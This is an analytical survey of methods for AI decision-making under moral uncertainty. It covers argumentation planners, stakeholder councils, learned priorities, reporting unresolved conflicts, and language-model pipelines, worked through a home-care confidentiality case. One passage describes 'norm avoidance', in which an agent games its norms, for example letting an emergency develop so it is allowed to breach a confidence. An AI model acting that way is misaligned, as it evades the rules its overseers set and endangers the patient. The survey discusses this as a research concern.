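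Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an invented university library, whose system could recommend a book to help a student revise for a test, but only by using other students' borrowing records. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, with a 0.05 chance that the other students would find out. The program recommended the book when only passing mattered, and also when discovery was as bad as passing was good. It did not recommend the book when discovery was five times as bad, because the expected value was then 0.29 with the recommendation and 0.30 without it. It also made no recommendation when discovery belonged to a class of harms that no number of passes could outweigh.

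A utilitarian would get the same four answers by comparing expected values. The option with the highest expected value always survives the second question, so the procedure adds nothing for someone who consults only one utilitarian theory. The fifth test added a rule against misusing data to the original aim of helping the student pass. Recommending the book broke the rule in every outcome, while keeping quiet was objectionable only if the student failed, which had a probability of 0.7, so the program kept quiet. Kolker and colleagues warn that combining directly incompatible theories this way can produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

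### From one decision to a plan

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the procedure to sequences of decisions. They introduce it with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. The outcome in which the drug works attacks the argument for the beauty product, because a company that chose the product would have missed a foreseeable chance to save lives. If the research fails, the company gains nothing, but the argument for the beauty product still cannot attack the argument for research, because making the product never offered a better chance of saving lives.

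The Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process is a model for problems that take several steps. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The moral version replaces the single reward with several theories and records different information for each, such as a welfare total or whether anyone has broken a rule. The program compares whole policies, which specify what to do in every state at every time, and constructs an argument for each history that a policy could produce.

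The model also includes a weak ordering of the theories, meaning a ranking that allows ties. An attack based on one theory fails if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack. Theories with equal rank can all attack. The program then chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability:

non-acceptability of a policy = sum over its histories of (probability × number of attacks)

The paper also describes this figure as the probability of an objectionable outcome, counted for each theory. The two definitions differ because several arguments can attack the same history under one theory. Counting each theory once is safer because the total then doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides the rival outcomes. The published results seem to use this definition.

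The test problem is an old dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. A new supply will arrive in 200 minutes, which the model divides into ten-minute steps. At each step, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying if he takes hers. If he sets out for her house, he also has a 0.2 chance of being caught.

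| Theories and ranking | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

When a different rule allowed theft with compensation, Hal left the larger of two sums of money and the figure was 0.147.

The 0.109 in the first row falls to 0 when Hal's welfare ranks first, so the attacks behind it must come from the theory that counts Carla's welfare. That theory can attack only histories in which she dies. Kolker and colleagues suggest instead that the figure comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. The rule against stealing has a surprisingly small effect, probably because Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can take anything.

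The problem has 286 combinations of state and time. Average running times ranged from 52 to 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, with four or eight candidate policies left to compare using the arguments. The search is supposed to skip unpromising combinations, but it still expanded 84% to 95% of the total. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

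They also let the designer set a budget for ordinary costs. Without one, a system that manages a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company went bankrupt.

### What an attack counts for

The procedure never converts welfare into duties, but it adds up objections from different theories. Each objection's weight is the probability of the outcome it applies to. Objections are therefore compared in a common unit, in which a grave objection counts the same as a mild one if their outcomes are equally likely.

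In the patient's case with two theories, suppose that his probability of collapse were 0.99 if the service did nothing, 0.95 if it sent the nurse, and still 0.05 if it told his daughter. Sending the nurse would have a non-acceptability of 0.95 and telling the daughter would still have 1, so the service would keep the secret. It would do the same if a thousand lives were at stake. With equal ranks, an option that is certain to break an absolute rule can at best tie with an option that only the utilitarian opposes.

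Adding virtue and care ethics to the patient's original case shows the opposite problem, in which a mild objection counts for too much. Assume that these two judge the choice itself, so that their objections apply whatever happens afterwards:

| Theory | A: tell the daughter | B: do nothing | C: send the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Deontological | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
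| Care | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.26 |

C wins comfortably when the deontologist only permits or forbids options. But if she also has a mild reservation about the nurse's visit and ranks it below doing nothing, as in the original scores, C gets another full point against it. This raises C's total to 2.26, so the service chooses A, the only option she forbids, because its total is 2.00.

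Ranking the theories avoids this kind of counting, but it has the same weakness as My Favourite Theory. If one theory ranks alone at the top, it blocks every lower-ranked attack on the policy it favours, and none of its own attacks can apply to that policy. That policy therefore always wins, and the other theories matter only when the top theory is indifferent. With utilitarianism at the top, the service tells the daughter. If the top theory is a deontology that only forbids policies, the other three theories choose between B and C, and they all prefer C.

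### The Jiminy advisor

In Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre's program, named after Jiminy Cricket, the arguments come from stakeholders instead of moral theories. Each member of its "moral council" represents one stakeholder's norms. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where that is illegal. The parents' norms require the home to alert them but not the police. The manufacturer's norms protect its customers' privacy, and the law's norms require a call to the police. The teenager could undercut the legal argument by claiming a medical purpose, but the home has observed that the smoking is recreational. Two acceptable sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against.

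To choose between them, the program uses a ranking of values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers, and health. It also needs a principle for comparing sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first has one that ranks at least as high. Only the set for calling the police includes legality, so the home calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, the first set is at least as good if every value in it ranks at least as high as some value in the second. Both sets include health, which ranks last, so they tie.

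If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic principle would imply that the home should not call the police. The name "democratic" is misleading, because the highest-ranked value alone decides the outcome whenever only one of the sets contains it.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop the fixed ranking because stakeholders may not agree on one. The new program looks for conflicting obligations at four levels, and stops when it finds none:

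1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms imply separately, and compares the results.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments together, so that they can attack one another.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies further norms about whose view should prevail in which circumstances. For example, the law might override everyone else when a life is in danger.

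The third level can reveal arguments that no stakeholder has alone. In an example about a smart speaker, the manufacturer's norms count a company registered in Norway as doing business there, and the law's norms require companies doing business there to comply with European data protection law. Together these norms produce an argument against collecting data without permission, and nobody has to rank the manufacturer against the law.

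But priorities can affect the result before the fourth level. In the same example, the speaker's user wants it both to protect privacy and to report grave dangers to society. Liao and colleagues count privacy against reporting, but not the reverse. The argument for reporting therefore loses to the argument for privacy, though the two norms have no explicit ranking.

The program also lets permissions override obligations, because permissions express exceptions. For example, a duty of confidentiality can have an exception for clients who threaten themselves or others. If the home-care service adopted this exception, the main question would be whether giving up heart medicine counts as a threat to oneself. Whoever defined "threat" would therefore decide whether the system may tell the daughter.

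### Learning priorities from cases

A system could also learn its priorities from feedback. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The agent might knock someone into the dangerous water below or find someone who has already fallen in. It uses default rules, which link a fact to an obligation but allow exceptions. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push them off.

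The agent can start without these rules and learn them from a "moral judge". If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the agent adds that rule. If two obligations conflict, the judge's feedback teaches the agent which takes priority. Other parts of the system then make the agent comply, for instance by blocking moves that would push somebody off the bridge.

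In early tests, the agent learned such rules and acted on them. But the judge in the prototype was a program that followed rules, so the tests provide little evidence about what an agent would learn from human judges who disagree.

A learned priority applies wherever the same facts hold, so the agent is consistent but can be crude. Dargasz suggests that an agent that puts rescue first could justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. In this environment, the person it pushes will also drown unless the agent comes back in time. A priority between the two kinds of reason doesn't depend on how many people are on the bridge or how likely the rescue is to succeed. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as an objection, and considers using expected outcomes to set priorities in future work, which would bring back some of the numbers that the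 reasons were meant to replace.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines the two designs by having a council of arguing advisors supervise a learning agent. People often have to write the norms and their exceptions by hand, so he proposes an algorithm that extracts the reasons behind the advisors' decisions. He also identifies "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms. For example, a home-care system that may break a confidence only in an emergency could let an emergency develop so that it is allowed to share the information.

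### Who sets the priorities

Kolker and colleagues leave the choice and ranking of theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. In 2018, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to rank values, though users might choose their own ranking for systems that can do little harm. In a later summary of the Jiminy advisor, Liao, Pardo and colleagues say that the source of its priorities depends on the domain, and they assume its norms are given.

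The 2018 paper leaves two challenges open. The first is how to decide on the ranking of values. The paper suggests that another layer of argument may be needed, but that layer could also end in a tie and need its own priorities. The second is fairness, because a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, can write them to win.

A manager can understand and dispute a priority, such as the rule that the law prevails in an emergency, much more easily than a weight, such as a credence of 0.35 in deontology. That rule can also apply to emergencies alone, whereas a single ranking of theories applies everywhere.

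If nobody sets priorities, the planning program can treat the theories as equals and count their objections, with the results shown above. The Jiminy advisor may end up with two equally acceptable recommendations. Its designers can specify a default for dilemmas that all four levels fail to resolve, but someone still has to choose that default.

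## Reporting a conflict without resolving it

The procedures described so far are all meant to produce a choice, even if the designer has to supply a default for cases they can't settle. Some philosophers think that in some moral conflicts, no ranking of the options is correct. If they are right, a system that ranks the options anyway misleads its users.

### Arguments for leaving a conflict open

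W. D. Ross thought we can be certain that a promise gives us one duty and that somebody's distress gives us another, but that we have to judge which duty is stronger in a particular case. The person deciding should study the details as closely as she can, but she has no formula for checking her answer and may get it wrong. This is a modest view, since one of the options can still be right even if fixed weights cannot identify it.

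In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argued that ultimate aims such as liberty and equality can conflict in principle, so that no amount of knowledge or good organisation would let us have all of them in full. He also thought belief in a final harmony was dangerous, because people who expect one will sacrifice almost anyone to reach it. But options can sometimes be ranked even when the values behind them conflict. Nearly everyone would break a trivial confidence to save a life, for example, even though the two values are different in kind.

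Bernard Williams's argument from regret rests on a comparison he made in 1965. If two of your beliefs conflict and you discover that one is false, you drop it, but if two desires conflict and you act on one, the other often survives. Williams thought moral claims are more like desires in this respect. So even if the home-care service is right to tell the daughter (option A), it has still broken the patient's confidence and owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology. A total score for A doesn't show this obligation. That is a good reason to record the losing claim, but not to avoid ranking the options.

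Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both argue against the ranking itself, using what Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls the small improvement argument. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You then improve the pie by adding whipped cream. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet. But you may well still think that neither is better, in which case the sorbet and the plain pie weren't equally good.

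Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, and that when a pear and a banana are incomparable, you may rationally choose the pear because you want it. Chang objects that if your wanting the pear matters, it should have counted from the start and would have made the pear better. If it doesn't matter, she argues, you have switched to a different choice.

She herself thinks the options are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. The difference between them has a size but doesn't favour either one. They are still comparable, since a thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a generous slice of pie.

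A weighted sum can't represent parity. With the credences used earlier, the service's expected choiceworthiness was 5.0 for telling the daughter (A) and 4.9 for sending the nurse (C). If a better-trained nurse cut the chance of collapse from 26% to 25.2%, C would rise to 5.02 and overtake A. Someone who finds A and C hard to compare would probably still find them hard to compare after a change of less than one percentage point.

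Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, mentions a minority of philosophers who think such choices are hard only because we are ignorant. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so ignorance can't explain the dessert case. Nobody has that kind of authority over what to do about the patient, but she argues that in cases like his we can be practically certain (certain enough to act, given the stakes) that neither option is better. She concedes that this certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, so her argument is less secure in the patient's case than in the dessert case.

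### An action still has to be chosen

A manager could fairly answer that someone has to do something about the patient even if the options can't be ranked. Waiting amounts to doing nothing (option B), which only the deontologist ranks first. If the 30% risk of collapse is spread evenly over the month, each day of waiting carries a risk of about 1.2%.

This is a decisive objection to declining to act, but it doesn't show that one option is better than the others. A system can leave the options unranked and still keep inaction from settling the matter, provided it states what will happen if nobody decides, estimates the harm from each day of delay, and gives somebody a deadline.

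Chang argues that we can choose between options that are on a par by committing to one. In the example from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners, and by committing to Harry you make him the best person to spend your life with. This is plausible when the life is your own, but a manager who commits to telling the daughter doesn't make that the better option for the patient. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies parity to groups of stakeholders and concludes that weighing the options becomes political, because the stakeholders differ in their interests and power. The patient would want to know who made the decision and whether anyone represented him.

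### What an open report should contain

A report that leaves a conflict between moral theories unresolved should state where the theories agree, exactly where they disagree, and whether each disagreement is about facts or values. It should also identify any option that no theory ranks last, and state who decides.

In the patient's case, the utilitarian and the care ethicist rank the options A, C, B. The deontologist ranks them B, C, A, and the virtue ethicist C, B, A. Four lenses make six pairs, and each pair can disagree about three comparisons, which gives 18 chances to disagree:

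| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Pairs of lenses that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Utilitarian, care | Deontological, virtue | 4 of 6 |
| A or C | Utilitarian, care | Deontological, virtue | 4 of 6 |
| C or B | Utilitarian, virtue, care | Deontological | 3 of 6 |

The total is 11 of 18, which is close to the highest possible total for four lenses. That maximum is 12, because an even split produces the most disagreement on any comparison. The count also doesn't measure the strength of each judgment. The utilitarian and the care ethicist are counted as agreeing completely, although one gives the nurse's visit 2 out of 10 and the other gives it 7.

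C is the only option that doesn't come last under any lens. This is worth reporting, but the standard is easy to meet. If the list included publishing the patient's medical record, that would presumably come last under every lens, and A, B and C would all meet it. So the report should also mention that C only narrowly avoids last place under the utilitarian lens.

One way to find out whether a disagreement is factual is to change an estimate and see whether the ranking changes. If a nurse's visit lowered the risk of collapse to below 10%, instead of to 26%, the utilitarian would put C first and would agree with the virtue ethicist that C beats A. Only the care ethicist would still prefer A to C, so the decision would be much easier, even though the number of disagreements would fall only from 11 to 10. Records of similar visits might show whether the risk would be that low. No estimate of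 the nurse's success would change the deontologist's objection to A, which is about who may share the patient's information.

The question of who decides has an awkward feature here. The daughter has a large stake in the outcome, but the service can't consult her without revealing the secret. It can ask the patient whether he would let someone tell her. A report might read:

> For now, the service is keeping the patient's secret and doing nothing (B), with a risk of collapse of about 1.2% a day. A nurse's visit (C) ranks above B under three of the four lenses and last under none. The four lenses are evenly split between C and telling the daughter (A). She could act at once, but the patient is competent and asked us not to tell her. Evidence that visits work much better than we assume would change the utilitarian choice from A to C, but it would not remove the objection to A. The duty manager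 decides by 5 p.m. and should first ask the patient whether he would agree to A. If she chooses A without his agreement, we owe him an explanation. If she chooses B or C, the daughter will be caring for him without knowing about the risk, and we should offer her more support.

### Applying the user's values or questioning them

The advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose would avoid most of this by applying the manager's own principles. To stop people from using it for bad ends, a panel of moral experts would add basic filters, for example against advice to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that these filters would make the advisor unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, but think it would still be useful for most everyday decisions. A filter against breaking confidences would be harder to defend in home care, because a manager would especially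 want advice in cases like the patient's.

The design works well for personal choices, such as finding eggs from hens kept in decent conditions. It works badly in the patient's case because the manager supplies the principles, but the patient and his daughter bear the consequences. Whether the service keeps his secret could depend on who the manager is.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, also object that the user is too passive, because she can accept the advice without understanding how it follows from her values. They add that she has little reason to question those values once she has entered them. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to prompt some reflection. For example, a utilitarian whose advisor tells her to give away most of her income may decide that utilitarianism demands too much. Lara and Deckers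 suspect that people will more often defer to a machine they consider reliable.

Their alternative starts with the user's answer and then questions it. The assistant would check her factual claims, point out unclear concepts and faulty logic, and explain the main positions in the ethical debate. It might also warn her that she is short of sleep or hasn't eaten for hours. With the home-care manager, it could ask what she knows about the nurse's record, or whether she would also tell the daughter about a skipped vitamin pill. Questions like these are a good way to separate facts from values. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI would do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves.

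Lara and Deckers want the assistant to have no bias towards any ethical theory, but one of its functions seems biased. If a user justifies one judgement by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons regardless of the consequences, the assistant is supposed to press her for a higher criterion that makes the two coherent. Ross and Berlin would deny that she needs one. A neutral assistant could ask whether she has such a criterion and accept "no" as an answer.

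*AI Moral Enhancement* suggests using several AI dialogue partners, each trained in a different wisdom tradition, which would at least show where each challenge comes from. Any version of the dialogue takes time, so it suits training, or a service reviewing its confidentiality policy, better than a decision due within hours.

### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

Szabo and Modgil describe pluralistic alignment as an effort to make AI systems act in ways that respect the variety of ethical values in a society. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions for language models. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as some population would.

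The second version resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor. The third is useful for simulating a survey but strange as advice, because two managers who asked about the same patient could get opposite recommendations, much as in the moral parliament's lottery.

Presenting the range is the closest of the three to an open report. It suits a reader who has the time and authority to choose, such as an ethics committee drafting a policy. But a model can list perspectives on any question, even one with a clear answer. If the patient had collapsed and a paramedic asked what he had stopped taking, a survey of views on confidentiality would be evasive and possibly lethal. Parity does not justify such a response, since Chang thinks that many options are plainly better than others. If a model answers "it depends" to every question, its users cannot learn from its answers which cases are hard.

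A list can also give weak views more standing than they deserve. Four paragraphs of equal length suggest four equally strong positions, even if the service assigns more than twice as much credence to deontology as to virtue ethics. Adding the view that patients who skip their medicine deserve what happens to them wouldn't make the list fairer. The model should give the best objection to each view and indicate how much support the view has. It should also flag disputed facts for checking, such as the nurse's success rate, rather than present them as differences in perspective. Somebody still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and presenting the range as neutral hides that decision.

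### Passing hard cases to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and bring in a person. If options are incomparable, she thinks a machine may toss a coin. If they are on a par, nothing about the options makes a coin toss permissible, so someone has to commit to one. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, forcing a ranking on such options distorts the values involved. Wang is more permissive about small matters. A choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona may be hard in this sense, but picking one arbitrarily seems fine.

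A system has to detect hard cases before it can refer them. One standard technique, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that no other option matches or beats on all counts. It keeps all three options in the patient's case, but it also keeps both options in many pairs where one is obviously better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where the technique keeps the second option because it is better on one count, having cake.

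Wang suggests running several scoring models with slightly different weights and treating the choice as hard if they disagree. Suppose each credence in the patient's case can move up or down by as much as 0.05, as long as they still add up to 1. Some of the resulting sets favour A and others favour C, but none favours B. The system could then report to the manager that the choice is between A and C. Wang hasn't tested this idea. It also assumes that the scores share a unit, and someone has to choose the 0.05, which matters because the width of the range can make anywhere from hardly any to nearly all cases count as hard.

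Referral suits the home-care service because such cases are probably rare and a manager has hours to respond. It would fail in a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices on one journey and can't safely hand each one to the driver. People can still make the hard choice in advance by choosing the rule the machine will follow. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each. They eliminated any rule that another beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen a rule, an algorithm can rank the patients for each liver without referring the decision to anyone.

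## Having a language model carry out the analysis

Every method described so far needs somebody to assess the options under each theory first. A language model can do this from an ordinary description of the case, even if no programmer foresaw that case, and it can write out its reasons. Its assessments are less dependable than they look, though, because they can change with the wording of the question.

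### The usual procedure

Designers usually divide the work into four steps:

1. Restate the case in neutral language, with the options and the known facts.
2. Query the model separately under each theory, with a short description of the theory and the same restatement each time.
3. Collect a verdict on every option, the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
4. Combine the verdicts outside the model, using an aggregation rule chosen beforehand.

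Small errors in the first step can change the result. The home-care patient asked the system to keep his secret from his daughter. If the restatement says only that he asked for secrecy, a deontologist would have to forbid sending the nurse (C) as well as telling the daughter (A), which would leave doing nothing (B) as the only option.

In the third step, the model may output 95% confidence that deontology forbids telling the daughter. This number is easy to mistake for the option's score or for the service's credence in deontology, which is 0.35. It is also probably too high, since *Dropouts in Confidence*, by Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, cites several studies that found language models overconfident.

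The prompt should also allow the answer "I need to know more". *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a model that always produces a verdict may do well on standard tests and still fail in practice, where good advice often starts with a question. In the patient's case, the obvious question is why he stopped taking his medicine.

### One prompt for all the theories, or a debate

A single prompt that covers all four theories takes less computation, but the verdicts are not independent. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so its care verdict depends partly on the three verdicts it has already written. It might repeat their conclusion, or make care ethics disagree for the sake of variety. Separate queries remove this influence, but not biases that affect every query.

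In a debate, several instances of a model each argue for one theory, read the other answers and revise their own. This is a reasonable way to catch factual mistakes. If the utilitarian instance has overlooked that the patient may stop confiding in the service, another instance can point it out. But a debate can also produce agreement that the theories don't support. A deontologist has no reason to permit a breach of confidence just because three other theories favour it, but a model trained to be agreeable may well change its verdict. The moral parliament avoids this problem because its delegates bargain without changing their ethical views. A designer who uses debate should therefore record each instance's verdict before the debate starts, and accept later changes only if they correct a factual mistake or an error in reasoning.

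### An early version with trained classifiers

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built a system of this kind without a chatbot. They trained three copies of a language-processing model on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined the outputs by maximising expected choiceworthiness, with equal credences and variance normalisation. To calculate the virtue score, the program picked whichever of 695 character traits best fitted an action and used a dictionary's rating of how positive that word is.

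On short everyday examples, the combined system matched ordinary moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate classifiers. This gain is weaker support for combining theories than it appears, because averaging several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy whatever they were trained on. The training labels were also only loosely related to the theories. For utilitarianism, crowdworkers had rated the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas a utilitarian considers the well-being of everyone affected.

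Takeshita and colleagues then asked three doctoral students in philosophy to assess the system as an advisor. All three thought it would not help an expert, and two thought it would not help anyone else either, because it gave no reasons. The researchers had expected the three separate verdicts to work as a kind of explanation, but accepted that this expectation was wrong. Later systems use models that can at least write out reasons.

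### Combining verdicts like sensor readings

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes a system that queries a language model once for each of five ethical perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. In each answer, the model divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions. The system then combines the answers using Dempster–Shafer theory, which engineers use to merge evidence from several sensors, and uses the result as a reward for training a simulated robot.

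The patient's case can show how the rule works. Dividing each lens's scores by their total turns them into beliefs:

| | A: tell the daughter | B: do nothing | C: send the nurse | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Virtue | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Care | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Weighted average | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 | |
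| Final belief | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | |

The weights come from the beliefs themselves. For each lens, the program measures how far its beliefs are from those of every other lens (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two lenses agree exactly). It also measures the entropy of the beliefs, or how evenly the lens spreads them. Then:

weight of a lens ∝ e^(entropy) ÷ average distance from the other lenses

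Care gets the largest weight because it partly agrees with both sides. Utilitarianism gets the smallest, mainly because its beliefs are the most concentrated on one option.

The last row applies Dempster's rule, which multiplies two sources' beliefs in each option and rescales the results to add up to 1. Applied directly to the four lenses, it would put all the belief in C, because A and B each have a 0 from somebody. That is the same problem as the zeros in the Nash product. Dubey and colleagues follow an existing method that avoids it by combining the weighted average with itself, once fewer than the number of lenses. With four lenses, this amounts to raising each average to the fourth power and rescaling:

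final belief in C = 0.42⁴ ÷ (0.35⁴ + 0.23⁴ + 0.42⁴) ≈ 0.64

These steps suit sensors but not moral theories. If one of four thermometers in a room disagrees with the others, it is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with the rest may be the true one. Each further thermometer reading that agrees is new evidence, whereas counting a single average four times creates confidence that nobody had. The steps also ignore the service's credences, so deontology gets less weight than care or virtue even though it had the highest credence.

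Duplicates distort the result more here than in a simple average, because two identical lenses make each other look reliable. If the designer lists utilitarianism twice, its combined weight doubles to 0.37 and deontology's falls to 0.15. The system would then tell the daughter, with a belief of 0.83.

### What the simulated robots did

Dubey and colleagues tested the method in two small simulations. In one, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. It should pass through the squares of five crying babies, which calms them, and avoid six sleeping ones. The trained robot did this almost perfectly, though one trained with hand-written rewards did even better. Some of the first robot's mistakes came from the language model (GPT-4o-mini), which sometimes stated that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then recommended going right. Going up would have brought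 the robot just as close to the milk.

In the other simulation, a car must avoid collisions while rescuing grandmothers trapped in traffic. The car trained on the five lenses rescued more grandmothers than one trained on simulated human feedback, but had more collisions than a car trained only to drive. The simulated feedback came from programs following ethical rules, so the comparison doesn't show how the system would do against real people's judgements. Dubey and colleagues leave such tests to later work and recommend the system only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

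They also ran each lens alone, and ran the model with only an instruction to behave as a moral agent. In the grid, the model woke more sleeping babies and calmed fewer crying ones with the plain instruction than with the five lenses, so naming a theory clearly changed the answers. In the car, the model stayed in its lane more and rescued fewer people under the consequentialist lens than under the others. This is odd because consequentialism is concerned with outcomes, and a rescue takes no time in this simulation. The result may reflect caution about collisions, but it could also be the model's own tendency toward inaction under a consequentialist label.

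### Pooling several models

A designer can reduce dependence on one model by asking several. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had GPT-4o-mini write a neutral summary of each. Several models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. They pool the models' ratings within each theory but don't combine the theories, so in the patient's case their method would give a deontological verdict less dependent on any one model, but no choice between A, B and C.

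The pooling alternates between two calculations. The program first uses all the models' ratings to estimate how likely each case is to be acceptable under a theory. It then uses these estimates to calculate how each model typically rates acceptable and unacceptable cases, and how much its ratings vary. Models whose ratings clearly and consistently distinguish the two kinds of case have more influence in the next round. The program repeats both calculations until the results stop changing much. GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, a wider gap than between Llama2-13B's averages of 0.53 and 0.40.

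As a test, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that rated every case 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, the pooled verdict agreed with the fake model more than with any real one, because extreme ratings move an average most. Their method gave the fake model little weight. This is an advantage, but the method defines a model's reliability as its agreement with the other models. If the other models all misapply deontology in the same way, a model that applies it correctly will look unreliable.

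That matters because the researchers also adjust models that disagree. They add new versions of the tokens (pieces of text) that make up a theory's name, and train the numbers that represent them until the model's ratings move towards the consensus. The rest of the model stays fixed, apart from a small added layer that produces the rating. They measured agreement with the consensus as an F1 score, where 100 is perfect:

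| Adjusted model | Models pooled | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | Four from different makers | 37.7 to 59.0 | 41.6 to 49.8 |
| Llama2-13B | The same four and Moonshot | 38.8 to 44.9 | 40.8 to 46.7 |
| Llama2-7B | Four Llama models | 39.8 to 37.9 | 43.1 to 39.1 |

The adjustment made Llama2-7B slightly worse on both theories. Yuan and colleagues explain that the four Llama models agreed too little to provide a useful target, and they consider it a strength that the method did not produce a false consensus. This explanation is plausible, but they also treat an improvement as a sign that the consensus contains real moral knowledge, so neither result would have counted against the method. A better test would compare the adjusted model's verdicts with those of deontologists.

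### Letting the model choose its grounds

In the systems above, the designer chooses the theories, but *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose. The model receives a list of 37 "grounds", drawn up with the philosopher Peter Railton, which includes moral theories, values and ways of handling uncertainty. It picks those most relevant to the case, then reasons from them in the user's language. The choice can vary with the language. For one situation, the model chose first-principles reasoning in English and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement, in Korean.

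Lee and colleagues tested this on dilemmas in six languages. Most of the dilemmas describe a character's values and ask whether an action would be acceptable to that character, with "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" as possible answers. Each question therefore has a correct answer, but the test measures how well a model applies someone else's values. Choosing grounds changed the average F1 score by +0.8, −0.5 and −3.5 points on three small models, so it did not improve performance overall.

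One reason is that the models often ignored the grounds they had picked. In an example about a fire chief who took wood that his crew had cut, a model picked ten grounds but explicitly used only two. Both favoured punishing him, so the model answered "yes". The correct answer was "ambiguous", because the character also cared about forgiving honest mistakes. After the researchers trained the models on examples of their own reasoning that had led to correct answers, the changes over the original models became +4.2, +3.0 and +0.6 points.

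Letting the model choose the grounds can also tilt an ethical analysis, even if nobody intends it, because the model has already read the case. A designer who picks the theories after seeing the scores can tilt the result in the same way. If the model picked only rights-based grounds for the patient, the report would not mention what the daughter needs. A service could keep the four lenses compulsory and let the model suggest additional grounds.

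### Whether models can reason within a named theory

Most tests of moral ability check whether a model's answers match human judgements. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that this may not measure moral reasoning adequately. Matching human judgements is an especially unsuitable test of how well a model applies a single moral theory, because applying utilitarianism faithfully will sometimes produce a verdict that most people reject.

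*MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasoning instead. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether it identifies a particular consideration. Another language model checks which criteria a response meets, and important criteria count for more. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, both sets of arguments got nearly equal scores, so the criteria don't seem to favour either side of a dilemma.

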